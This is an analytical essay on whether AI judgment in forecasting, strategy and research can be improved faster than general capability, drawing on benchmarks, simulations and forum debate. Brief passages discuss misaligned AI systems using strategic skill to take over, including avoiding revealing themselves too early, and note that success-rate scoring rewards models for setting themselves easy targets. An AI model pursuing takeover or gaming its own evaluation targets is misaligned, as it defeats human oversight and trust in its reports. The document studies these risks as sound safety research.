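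On its own, the evidence from the game is fairly modest. The interval around −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. The effect was clearest for treasuries, which fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games. Without treasuries, one of the four kinds of question, the correlation at the longest horizon is only −0.26, which could easily be chance. Many of the 28 models are closely related, but the effect got stronger when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families (−0.68). It also appeared among OpenAI's ten models alone (−0.80).

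### Growth that stops

As capability increased, the lower end of the models' forecasts changed little, but the upper end rose because the more capable models detected fast growth and extrapolated it. When growth stopped, their upper estimates were far too high.

To test this explanation, the researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grow exponentially until a public-health intervention brings them down. The models received 60 days of growth as unlabeled numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. For comparison, other series grew linearly before a similar drop. The table gives the correlation between capability and CRPS performance for these series and for several historical datasets.

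| Series | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth, temporary drop | +0.61 |
| Straight-line growth, permanent drop | +0.70 |
| Covid-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| Measles, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| Measles, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
| Influenza, modern US data | +0.14 |

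More capable models handled the drops well when the earlier growth was linear, so a sudden drop alone doesn't cause the problem. Merrill and colleagues attribute it to accelerating growth combined with a break in the trend. Influenza fits this explanation, since even the most explosive historical flu epidemics overshot by much less than severe measles outbreaks.

However, the tests include no cases where accelerating growth continues. Every simulated epidemic included an intervention, and Merrill and colleagues chose the Covid-19, house-price and hyperinflation data because the trend had already broken. A forecaster who expected every boom to collapse would do well on all of these tests without being wise. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that, because they selected the data this way, they can't say how often models would fail like this in actual use.

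The measles data are better in this respect because the researchers did not select for severity. They used every suitable season in each US state from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine, for a total of 1,339 series. Each model received case numbers for the first 12 weeks of a season and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. More capable models were better at forecasting two weeks ahead, about equal at eight, and worse from twelve weeks on.

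Even here, the more capable models were better calibrated at the upper end of their forecasts, so calling them worse calibrated would be an overstatement. For a well-calibrated forecaster, 90% of outcomes should fall below the forecast's 90th percentile. For measles at 16 weeks, only 21% did for the average model, so the models' high estimates were usually too low. More capable models came closer to the correct 90% (a correlation of +0.54), and the same was true in the game (+0.53).

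They still had worse CRPS because they occasionally overshot by enormous amounts. At 20 weeks, five models had an average CRPS of more than 100,000 cases, while the three Mistral models, which are older and weaker, averaged about 400 at 16 weeks. A few series can determine such an average. The measles result also depends on the Mistral models. Without them, the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 and could be due to chance.

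Which score matters depends on the decision. A hospital manager asking whether cases will exceed the number of beds needs a good probability for that one threshold, and a more capable model will probably give a better one. An official deciding how much vaccine to buy needs to know how high case numbers might go, and an estimate that is a thousand times too high could be worse than none. Large mistakes are more likely to come from errors about how high the numbers might go than from errors about a single threshold, so CRPS seems the better guide for judging wisdom.

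By default, this part of forecasting gets worse as models become more capable, at least over the range of models in the study. As with sycophancy in the 2024 models, just preventing a decline would count as a separate contribution. However, the most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released much stronger models since, so we can't tell from these data whether the trend has continued.

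### Scale and further training

A comparison of 28 models from different companies can't show what causes the overshooting, so Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1. At each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, they tested a base model and one that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. Each model continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series, ten times each.

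The table gives the average CRPS at 210 days, leaving out the most extreme series. Lower is better.

| Model | Simulated epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, further training | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, further training | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

The simulated populations had at most a million people, so the largest model's errors on the epidemics were absurdly large. Increasing model size and training further each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and doing both made them much worse than doing either alone. Neither made much difference on the straight-line series.

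Averages make the effect look more uniform than it was. For the smaller model, further training barely changed the error on a typical epidemic, but increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of epidemics. For the larger model, it increased the error on a typical epidemic about 34-fold, and at least tenfold on 63% of epidemics.

This experiment comes close to the ideal test of changing a single model, and it shows that training can change one part of judgment a lot, in this case for the worse. The damage can't be a general loss of skill with numbers, since the straight-line forecasts hardly suffered. But Meta's further training combines several methods, and the experiment can't show which of them did the harm. It also tested how models continue a list of numbers, which isn't how people normally ask for forecasts. If a developer found the harmful method and removed it, the same comparison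 would show whether the high estimates improved and what happened to capability.

### Knowing that trends break

The models received most of these series without labels, which may be why the more capable ones forecast worse. Merrill and colleagues tested this by adding context to the prompts. When the prompt named the country and the start date, the correlation for Covid-19 went from −0.49 to +0.39, so more capable models now tended to forecast better. The inverse relationship also disappeared for house prices and weakened for the simulated epidemics. For measles, a single sentence identifying the series as a communicable disease changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. For hyperinflation, naming the episode made no difference.

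Some of the improvement may come from memorization. A model that is told it is forecasting Covid-19 in Italy from a given date may have memorized what happened next, and a more capable model has probably memorized more. The measles sentence is more convincing evidence of judgment because it named no disease, state or year.

Ignorance doesn't explain the failure on hyperinflation either. The researchers asked four models what had been happening in each country at the time, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. When forecasting late-1980s Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 didn't use what it knew. It mentioned that a currency reform could end the inflation, but then went on "following the trend" and gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

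A general reminder that the trend might not continue didn't help with Covid-19 or hyperinflation either, although it weakened the effect for house prices. So better judgment here may require the model to consider how this kind of growth usually ends.

The models might also have done poorly because they reasoned too little. In all the tests outside the game, the researchers set models that can reason at length to do as little of it as possible, though anyone making an important forecast would do the opposite. In the game, where models kept their default settings, the effect was if anything stronger among the eleven that reasoned before answering (−0.56), though with so few models this could be chance. The researchers also repeated part of the measles test with long reasoning for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. It helped at some middle horizons but made little difference at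 16 and 20 weeks. Long reasoning therefore doesn't seem to fix the problem, but the researchers haven't repeated the full set of tests with it.

### How good AI forecasters have become

These failures occurred while AI systems were getting much better at forecasting in general. AI systems are usually compared with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several models with searches for recent information.

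ForecastBench has two types of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the Forecasting Research Institute considers in some ways the better test of human-like skill. The institute adds that the data are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and that the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. Comparing them with current systems therefore relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

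Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects to the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the superforecasters of 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teams that discuss and update do better. The company has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the criticism seems fair, because the benchmark compares AI systems with less than the best people can do.

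On ForecastBench's market questions, the AI systems can see the current market price, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A system that copies the price will be well calibrated if the market is, but the judgment comes from the traders. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, compared ForecastBench entrants with the prices they received, using figures from August 2026. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price. None did reliably better after allowing for the number of tests, since about 25 in 500 would pass a 5% threshold by luck. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so the superforecasters hadn't clearly beaten the market either.

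Metaculus, a forecasting platform, offers a more recent comparison because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same new questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the team of the best bots by about 20 points per question. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports a lead of 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer, and the summer lead is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually. An AI system won the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

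Each of these comparisons has weaknesses, and even FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, admits it. In The Transcript Desk's edited interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's Dan Schwarz claims that his systems are superhuman, but says that benchmarks, tournaments and market profits aren't very credible individually. Together, these comparisons make it likely that the best AI systems forecast about as well as strong human forecasters on questions that resolve within months, which they clearly didn't do a year earlier.

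It is less clear that judgment improved. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that AI systems generally have worse judgment than people but make up for it with research. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. In half an hour, a system can do research that would take the forecaster a week. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI system can do the analysis.

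If that is right, forecasting accuracy has risen mainly because general capability has. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that ordinary chat models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems, which also suggests that much of the progress comes from the underlying models. For most short-term forecasts, such as elections or interest rates, accuracy therefore appears to be improving quickly by default, which leaves little for a funder to add.

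### Forecasts with little to check them against

ForecastBench has so far used only questions about the probability that something will happen, so it couldn't detect the overshooting that appeared in Freeciv and the measles data. The institute that runs it, where Karger and his co-authors work, planned to add questions in autumn 2026 that require a range of values. These would show whether current systems still extrapolate growth too far when they can search for information and reason at length.

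Other types of forecast matter more for policy and are harder to score. One is the conditional forecast, which gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if a tax rises. According to an Astral Codex Ten article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before the article, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute's staff expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump.

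Policymakers usually want a still stronger kind of forecast, about what a decision would cause. If recessions tend to follow elections that the opposition wins, the opposition may be to blame, or voters may have turned to it because the economy was already getting worse. Nobody can rerun the election to find out. But in Freeciv, a researcher can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times. The institute is using the game to measure how much worse AI systems are at causal questions than at ordinary ones. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but that gap might be similar in both.

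Long-term forecasts, like grand strategy, are hard to evaluate because scoring them can take decades. Schwarz reports that one of the best forecasters he knows expects AI systems to beat him on near-term questions, but the forecaster thinks he would have a huge advantage in a world transformed by advanced AI. Schwarz expects AI to catch up there too, but concedes that this is hard to test. The disagreement matters because the case for speeding up AI wisdom first is mainly about a world changing in unfamiliar ways.

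Astral Codex Ten notes that both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before and adjust a little, but extrapolating the trend might have worked better for AI. Some experts reply that even good forecasters get some questions wrong, and that many of these misses may amount to a single error because AI abilities rise together.

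This is the opposite of the mistake capable models made with measles and hyperinflation, where they relied too heavily on the trend. Training a model to predict that all rapid growth will stop would probably improve its forecasts of epidemics and worsen its forecasts of AI. The model needs to distinguish trends that are about to break from those that will continue. Developers can train and test that skill on thousands of past epidemics, but AI has only one history.

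## Strategic insight and its spillover into capability

Strategists have to estimate how likely events are, as forecasters do, and also decide what to do about them, usually while other people are making plans of their own. An AI system that does this well could help people avoid disasters, but the same ability would help it, or its users, gain power.

### Four parts of strategic insight

Good strategy starts with framing the problem. A company that is losing customers may have set its prices too high, let its product decline or missed a new competitor, and each diagnosis leads to a different plan. Rudolf Laine thought AI would find it hard to fix the strategic error of working within the wrong paradigm, which is a failure of framing. A strategist also has to predict what others will think and do. Someone drafting a treaty needs this skill to find terms that both sides will keep, and a fraudster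 needs it to work out what a victim will believe.

Strategic insight also helps people choose what to work on. A safety team that can run only one experiment has to pick the one that would teach it most, and the head of research at an AI company makes the same kind of choice in order to build stronger models sooner. Finally, strategic insight helps people notice a failing plan early enough to drop it, which can save a government from a disastrous policy or a would-be dictator from a badly planned coup.

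None of the four includes choosing good goals, so a system could have all four and still pursue terrible ones. They also differ somewhat from technical skill, at least in people. *Good research takes are not sufficient*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that strategic thinking about AI requires enough technical knowledge to notice when one is deeply confused, but hardly depends on writing efficient code. It adds that good research shows someone can pursue ambitious goals, but not necessarily that they can tell which goals will matter once AGI arrives.

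### The double edge

In *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai revisits an old argument with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which around 2013 planned to build a world-altering AI with good values. Dai thinks people had enough reason to reject the plan even if the technical problem had turned out to be easy. For example, a small team that needed speed and secrecy could not have had its work checked properly. One participant in the discussion disagreed, and would probably have wanted the plan to go ahead if the team had found a real solution, checked it many times and settled how to govern the result.

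Dai is most troubled by how few people objected at the time. He takes this as a sign that humans are terrible at strategy, and he fears that AI systems may be too, relative to their technological abilities. He writes that improving AI strategic competence may therefore be "of paramount importance", but that it is also "even more of a double-edged blade" than improving philosophical competence.

Dai gives strategy such weight because it can partly make up for bad philosophy. Someone good at strategy but bad at philosophy can still suspect that there are dangers nobody has understood yet, and slow down, while someone with the opposite strengths might avoid every philosophical mistake and still blunder. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Dai hopes that competent enough AI systems would recognise that letting AI improve itself is too dangerous, and would help people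 arrange a pause. But he warns that if these systems are misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from the ones people intended, better strategy would help them take over.

A small calculation shows how much depends on alignment. Suppose that extra strategic skill does an amount of good $G$ if the systems are aligned and an amount of harm $L$ if they aren't, and that the probability of alignment is $q$. Adding the skill is worthwhile on average if $qG > (1-q)L$, which means

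$$q > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

$q$ has to be above 50% if the harm would be as large as the good, and above 90% if the harm would be nine times as large. The threshold is probably lower for philosophical competence, because good philosophy gives a hostile system less help in seizing power. Dai therefore recommends his approach to people who are relatively confident that AI systems of roughly human ability will be aligned.

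This danger differs from capability spillover. A project that improved only strategy would have no spillover by the earlier formula, because the benchmarks behind a general capability score include few long contests against opponents. But the system would be better at winning such contests, and people would need more wisdom to handle it safely. A funder who checked only the capability score could miss the main risk.

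Dai thinks strategy may be much easier to improve than philosophy, because it's clearer what good strategy is and because high-level strategy is continuous with simpler kinds that developers can already train. But this continuity is also a reason to expect strategic skill to improve without a special effort. Ben Goldhaber, who works for the funder Coefficient Giving but was speaking for himself, replied that he expects strategic competence "to largely track general model capabilities". Another reader expected it to improve regardless, because it fits well with what developers are already working on. If they are right, a strategy project would add danger early and contribute little beyond ordinary progress.

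### Why strategy is hard to score

Researchers have to measure strategic skill to check Goldhaber's expectation, but real decisions provide very little evidence of it. Suppose that a good strategist's plans succeed 60% of the time and a mediocre one's 50%. A researcher would need nearly 400 independent decisions from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Nobody makes that many decisions about wars or new technologies, and the results would take too long to arrive.

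Simulations avoid the delay. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) has AI agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients over several rounds of offers. It has to infer what customers want and how satisfied they are from sales records and social media. Meanwhile, the economy changes and competitors raise customers' expectations. The test therefore requires all four parts of strategic insight.

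Most models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more than the starting sum, even counting only each model's best run. A program that follows fixed rules beat every model, though its author may have known how the simulation worked, which would make the comparison a little unfair. Even so, great skill at coding and data analysis was clearly not enough to run the company well.

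*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test in which agents manage a startup for a simulated year. Staff costs grow, and some clients try to exploit the company. Of 12 models, only three consistently ended with more than the $200,000 they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of $1.27 million, and GLM-5 averaged $1.21 million at about an eleventh of the running cost. One common failure was taking on too much at once.

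These results loosely fit Goldhaber's view. The models that made money in CEO-Bench were among the most capable available in June 2026. But each model had only three runs in each simulation, and in CEO-Bench even the best models didn't profit consistently, so small differences in rank mean little. Developers have since released stronger models.

A more basic weakness is that the simulations reward winning. The score in CEO-Bench is the cash on hand at the end, so an agent loses nothing by letting its product decay in the last few weeks. A company can score well with no customers left. Claude Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base, became passive once it had a cash reserve, and lost all its customers midway. Claude Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and was still adjusting its strategy late in the simulation, which looks like better judgment about when to change a plan. Neither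 benchmark measures whether the company's goal was worth pursuing or gives an agent credit for declining to compete.

### Research judgment

The ability to choose experiments is easier to test, because researchers can run the experiments a model rejected as well as the ones it preferred. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six current models seven recent papers on language processing. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five cheap experiments per paper. For each experiment, it set a threshold for the result and estimated the probability that the result would pass it. It then ranked the five from most to least worthwhile. Other AI systems ran the experiments and judged the results.

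The judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. About three in five proposals from the four larger models met this standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller ones, GPT-6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.3. The ability to propose good experiments therefore seems to rise with general capability.

It was less clear that the models could tell which of their proposals were best. Their first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would be, but there was no evidence that it was better than the experiment they had written first. Their forecasts beat a base rate, but fresh copies of the same models that had not searched the literature or read the code forecast about as well. With only seven papers, the study could have missed a modest skill at choosing. The judges were also AI models, including two of the six under study, so they may share the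 blind spots of the models they assessed.

Kanke also found that scoring strategy by success rate would reward models for setting themselves easy targets. Among sound experiments, the results met the model's own threshold 25% of the time for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 52% of the time for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The GPT models usually set stricter tests. In one case, four sets of proposals included much the same experiment, and the judges thought all four results supported the idea. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

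Training can improve some research judgment without a more capable model. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work better. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported that 8-billion-parameter models trained on past comparisons could outperform leading models at this task. The small models also did fairly well on benchmarks outside language research.

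This resembles the test suggested earlier for Chris Leong's claim that wisdom may not need strong models. On this narrow task the specially trained weak model won, so the skill is at least partly separable from general capability. But this does little to help someone who wants wisdom first, because the main use of the skill is to save AI researchers from wasting time and computing power on ideas that fail. A laboratory that uses the small model will make faster progress, even if the model itself is no more capable than before. The model also learns only which ideas work, not which are worth pursuing, because its training data record which idea scored higher on a benchmark.

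### Spillover from strategy games

Developers could also train strategic skill directly by having models play games against copies of themselves. Games provide quick feedback and an endless supply of opponents. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models this way on noughts and crosses, simplified poker and a simple negotiation game. The models then improved at mathematics and general reasoning, although the training included no mathematics problems.

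This is probably because the games teach habits that are useful elsewhere. In poker, a player has to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. This kind of reasoning became more common during training, eventually appearing in 78% of the games examined, and the models also used it in their solutions to mathematics problems. Training on 25,000 games played by a stronger model also improved several mathematics scores, but self-play helped more.

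Spillover is not automatic, because models trained on games often learn tricks that work only in those games. *Stratagem* (2026) addresses this problem by giving extra reward for abstract reasoning that doesn't depend on the particular game, and reports substantial gains in mathematics, general reasoning and coding. A developer could presumably reduce the spillover by rewarding game-specific reasoning instead, but a model that could negotiate only within a game would be no use to a diplomat. The habits that transfer from games to real strategy are probably much the same ones that transfer to mathematics.

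This is better evidence for Goldhaber's expectation than the business simulations, because the researchers changed the models' training and measured the effect on their other abilities. But improving at small games with fixed rules doesn't show that a model would give wiser advice about AI policy.

The Conceptual Reasoning Index comes closer to testing how well models frame unfamiliar problems. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) covers questions about philosophy and the future of AI on which evidence is scarce and nobody can verify the answer. The first part of the index, worth 60%, compares a model's ratings of arguments with those of experts. Another 20% measures consistency, for instance whether a model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The remaining 20% consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory. Experts disagree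 somewhat in their ratings, so even an ideal rater would score only about 85 on the first part. The highest realistic total is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100).

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, at 73.6. Scores for the companies' most capable models have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so conceptual reasoning has been improving along with general capability. However, Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash led their companies' other models on many benchmarks but not on this one. Some of the difference may be noise, but one model can evidently beat another from the same company on general tests and still score lower on conceptual reasoning.

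### Skill and trust

Goldhaber contrasts strategic competence with methods of reasoning that people and AI systems share and trust. He expects these shared methods to need deliberate work on validation, auditing and institutions. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, he imagines governments and ordinary people consulting advisers that reason reliably and whose reasoning others can trust. If an intelligence explosion were dangerous, the advisers would say so, and everyone would know that everyone else was hearing the same warning.

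A simple game shows what advisers trusted by both sides could add to individual skill. Two companies can each pause or race. If both pause, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the one that races gets 3. Let $p$ be the probability that the other company pauses. Pausing is worth $4p$ on average, and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p$, so pausing is better when $p$ is above two thirds. Even two brilliant strategists would both race if they distrusted each other enough to put $p$ below two thirds, but the advisers could raise $p$ enough for both to pause.

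But if being the only one to race were worth 5, each company would do better by racing whatever the other did, and trusting each other's reasoning would not help. They would need an enforceable agreement. Goldhaber's proposal therefore works best if racing is so dangerous that even the winner would regret it, and if the advisers can make that clear.

This kind of trust seems unlikely to appear automatically. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Goldhaber notes that AI companies have an incentive to train away concerns their systems express about AI development. A more capable system could also be better at sounding trustworthy, which makes independent checks more necessary. Cryptographic methods need such checks too. In the discussion of MIRI's plan, Dai pointed out that experts have found flaws in widely used methods years after someone had "proved"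 them secure. People have reason to trust the methods that survive because many independent researchers have publicly tried to break them, which took institutions as well as clever cryptographers.

Auditing strategic advice would be harder, however, because auditors face the same slow and noisy feedback as everyone else. Goldhaber admits that the advice may be too hard to validate, and that building trustworthy advisers may take so much longer than building smarter ones that capability gets ahead of wisdom. In a comment to him, Dai argued that AI systems learn less from each example than people do and make up for it with enormous amounts of data, which don't exist for long-term strategy. If reasoning well about long-term strategy requires systems that learn from little data, building them would greatly advance general capability.

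Goldhaber replied that one could instead collect better data and feedback on hard-to-check reasoning, or build a structure around existing models so that they reason better together. The trained research forecasters are a small success for better data, in a field where past experiments supply the answers. The evidence for added structure is weaker. In Kanke's teams, two copies of a model drafted experiments, a third criticised them and a fourth made the final selection. The teams produced an average of 2.7 good experiments out of five, compared with 2.0 for a model working alone. The difference could be due to chance, and the teams cost over 50% more.

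### Which parts might be trained apart

Modelling other actors looks the hardest to separate from power. Predicting what an opponent will do helps in almost any contest, and training models to do this in games has improved their mathematics. Framing also seems to improve with general capability, though given the differences between models on the Conceptual Reasoning Index, it might be possible to improve it partly on its own. Small models can be trained to choose what to work on, but so far mainly in a form that speeds up AI research.

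The most promising candidate may be noticing when a step can't be undone. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10, so it gains 2 on average. Waiting a year would lose 1 but reveal whether the plan will work, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. If the plan is irreversible, it's better to wait. If people could cancel a failing plan and lose only 1, starting now would be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6, so it would be better to start. A system that overlooked this difference could make a terrible decision even if all its probabilities were right.

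Replaying saved games, as the Forecasting Research Institute does with Freeciv, could help teach a model to flag irreversible moves by showing whether any later play recovers what a move gave up. This feedback would not depend on who won. The skill would probably help an aggressive player less than better bargaining or deception would, since much of its benefit comes from holding back. It would still be somewhat useful to a system planning a takeover, which has to avoid revealing itself too early.

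No published experiment seems to have trained models to notice irreversible steps and then measured what else improved, so the case for separability here rests on argument alone. In *Define, measure, and improve reasoning qualities*, the blogger weyxie suggests measuring desirable qualities of reasoning alongside dangerous ones such as strategic deception. A developer could run the two-copy experiment described earlier with training on irreversible steps, then compare the copies on negotiation, deception and general capability. If only the specially trained copy became more careful and the two stayed level on everything else, at least one part of strategic insight would be separable in a way that favours safety.

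## Gaining wisdom early when the two cannot be trained apart

Developers can improve a model's calibration without making it more capable, but nobody has shown the same for strategy or philosophy. In the worst case, a model's wisdom would depend entirely on its capability. No training project could then make a model wiser than models of its capability are by default.

Even so, capability would set only the upper limit on how good a model's judgment can be. How much that judgment informs an important decision also depends on how people run the model, what they use it for, whether they follow its advice, and how much time they have. Each of these might still offer a way to speed up wisdom ahead of capability.

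### Elicitation

A model rarely gives its best answer to a hard question in one go. A scaffold is software that runs the model through several steps, such as searching for information, drafting an answer and criticising the draft. If scaffolds get better judgment from the same model, people can have a later model's judgment before that model exists.

The best measurements of how much scaffolds help come from forecasting tournaments on Metaculus. In autumn 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than bots that used the same model without a scaffold. Base models had been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a 2026 estimate puts the benefit of a good scaffold at about nine months of base-model progress. Dividing the smallest and largest leads by that monthly rate gives a range of about six to twelve months.

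A typical scaffold probably helps less, because these were the best bots in a large field and some of them must have done well partly by luck. Model capability also still mattered more than scaffolding. In earlier tournaments, simple bots with the newest models finished in the top five, and scaffolds began to make a visible difference only once nearly all the bot makers used such models. In experiments with prompts, better wording alone could not raise a weaker model to the level of the best models.

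The plan depends on whether scaffolds improve other skills as much as they improve judgment. The tournament tested only forecasting, but the winners' methods give some evidence. They used about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the other entrants, and most combined several forecasts. Search, repeated attempts and self-criticism probably help a coding agent just as much. Other habits of the winners, such as looking up how similar questions had turned out or refusing to give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, are more specific to forecasting and would do little to help someone build a stronger model.

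Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that even a small speed-up could matter if it changes the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose a dangerous ability is due in 20 months and good enough forecasting in 26. A scaffold that brings forecasting forward by nine months delivers it in month 17. If the same techniques also bring the dangerous ability forward by nine months, it arrives in month 11 and the order stays the same. Forecasting comes first only if the techniques bring the dangerous ability forward by less than three months. More generally, some spillover to other tasks doesn't rule out a benefit for the intended one, as *AI Tools for Existential Security* notes in a footnote in its PDF.

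The lead is also temporary, since the next generation of models may match it without help. Forethought thinks the work can still be worthwhile if the boost comes during a critical period, or if people use it to produce something lasting, such as training data. But the nine-month estimate is based on the pace of progress in 2025. If models improved twice as fast, the same gain in points would amount to a lead of only about four and a half months, so scaffolds would provide the least extra time during rapid progress, when people would need it most.

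The makers of forecasting bots could also see which scaffolds worked, because they could compare the forecasts with what happened. Someone who builds a scaffold for advice on the moral status of AI systems has no such check, and may end up with one that makes the answers longer and more impressive but no better.

### Use

People could also get more wisdom from existing models by asking them about more important things. Forethought wrote in 2026 that model quality had been the main obstacle, two years earlier, to tools for working out what is true. It added that many useful tools could probably run on current models, but nobody had built them. If so, some of the shortfall in wisdom comes from neglect, and a funder can reduce it without training any models.

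This assumes that current models are already good enough at the questions that matter. They probably are for some, such as finding precedents for a policy or spotting a well-known kind of mistake in a plan. But on a question unlike anything in its training, a model may be wrong in the same way every time, and running a thousand copies would then only repeat the error.

But a tool may not need good judgment of its own. In his closing comments for AI Impacts, David Manley distinguished helping people think from making AI systems wise, and pointed out that a system can help people think without being wise or philosophical itself. One of his examples was Richard Yetter Chappell's proposal for a map of the philosophical literature, which would show at a glance which objections nobody has answered. A model needs to read accurately to draw such a map, but it doesn't need to determine which side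 is right.

Manley's other example is harder to keep separate from the model's judgment. Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley proposed AI support for governments that would answer the questions officials asked and also those they should have asked. These systems would mostly summarise what human experts think at first, but later they would guide the discussion and eventually might largely replace it. Decisions would then depend on the model's judgment again, and the tool would be no wiser than the model's capability allowed.

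Wei Dai called AI strategic competence a double-edged blade, and one reader replied that developers could reduce the trade-off by deliberately building tools that make groups of people better at strategy. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes possible tools of this kind. With "ambient superforecasting", anyone could type a question about the future into something like a search engine and get a probability as good as a superforecaster's. With "scenario planning on tap", a user could explore the possible consequences of each course of action. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* paid researchers and builders for twelve weeks to start pilot projects on tools for coordination and for forming accurate beliefs. Several of the projects have continued, some with the foundation's support, according to a discussion on Forethought's newsletter.

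A tool that improves human strategy leaves the model's capability score unchanged, but it can still speed up AI development. A research director could use a scenario-planning tool to choose the next training run, just as a minister could use it to plan for a pandemic. Because the speedup comes from how people use the tool, it depends on who gets the tool and what it is designed to do.

Some tools look less likely than others to speed up AI capabilities. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) classes automated negotiation as peripheral to core AI progress. Such a tool could use confidential information from both sides to search for a deal without revealing either side's secrets to the other. An AI arms inspector could similarly check that a country was keeping a treaty without leaking what else it had seen. But as with strategic skill in general, a tool can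 have almost no capability spillover and still be dangerous. Forethought warns that better coordination could also help a small clique seize and keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats.

People who rely on these tools for long enough may also become worse at reasoning critically on their own, a risk Forethought calls epistemic dependency. That would undermine a route that works by improving human judgment.

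### Trust and adoption

When people mostly ignore an AI's advice, earning their trust can do more good than making the advice wiser, and it requires no change to the model. Suppose an AI adviser would warn of 80% of disasters, but leaders would act on only 20% of its warnings. It would prevent 16% of disasters. Improving the adviser so that it warns of 90% would raise that to 18%, while persuading leaders to act on 60% of its original warnings would raise it to 48%.

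Ben Goldhaber builds on this idea in *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*. He expects AI advisers to analyse policies and simulate their consequences. He compares them to navigation equipment on a ship heading down a rocky river towards a waterfall. The rocks are dangers such as misuse and coups, and the waterfall is an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. With good equipment, people would see the waterfall in time to steer away from it.

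The proposal assumes AI systems that are powerful but not superhuman, at least somewhat aligned, and not told what to conclude. Goldhaber insists that developers must not build advisers to promote a halt to superintelligence, because people would have no reason to trust a warning written in advance. He accepts that wise advisers might not recommend a halt.

If they did recommend one, everyone would know that others were hearing the same advice. Many people who had kept their worries to themselves because they thought they were in a minority might then speak up, and their example would encourage more. Goldhaber calls this a preference cascade and thinks it could be stronger than a poll or a petition.

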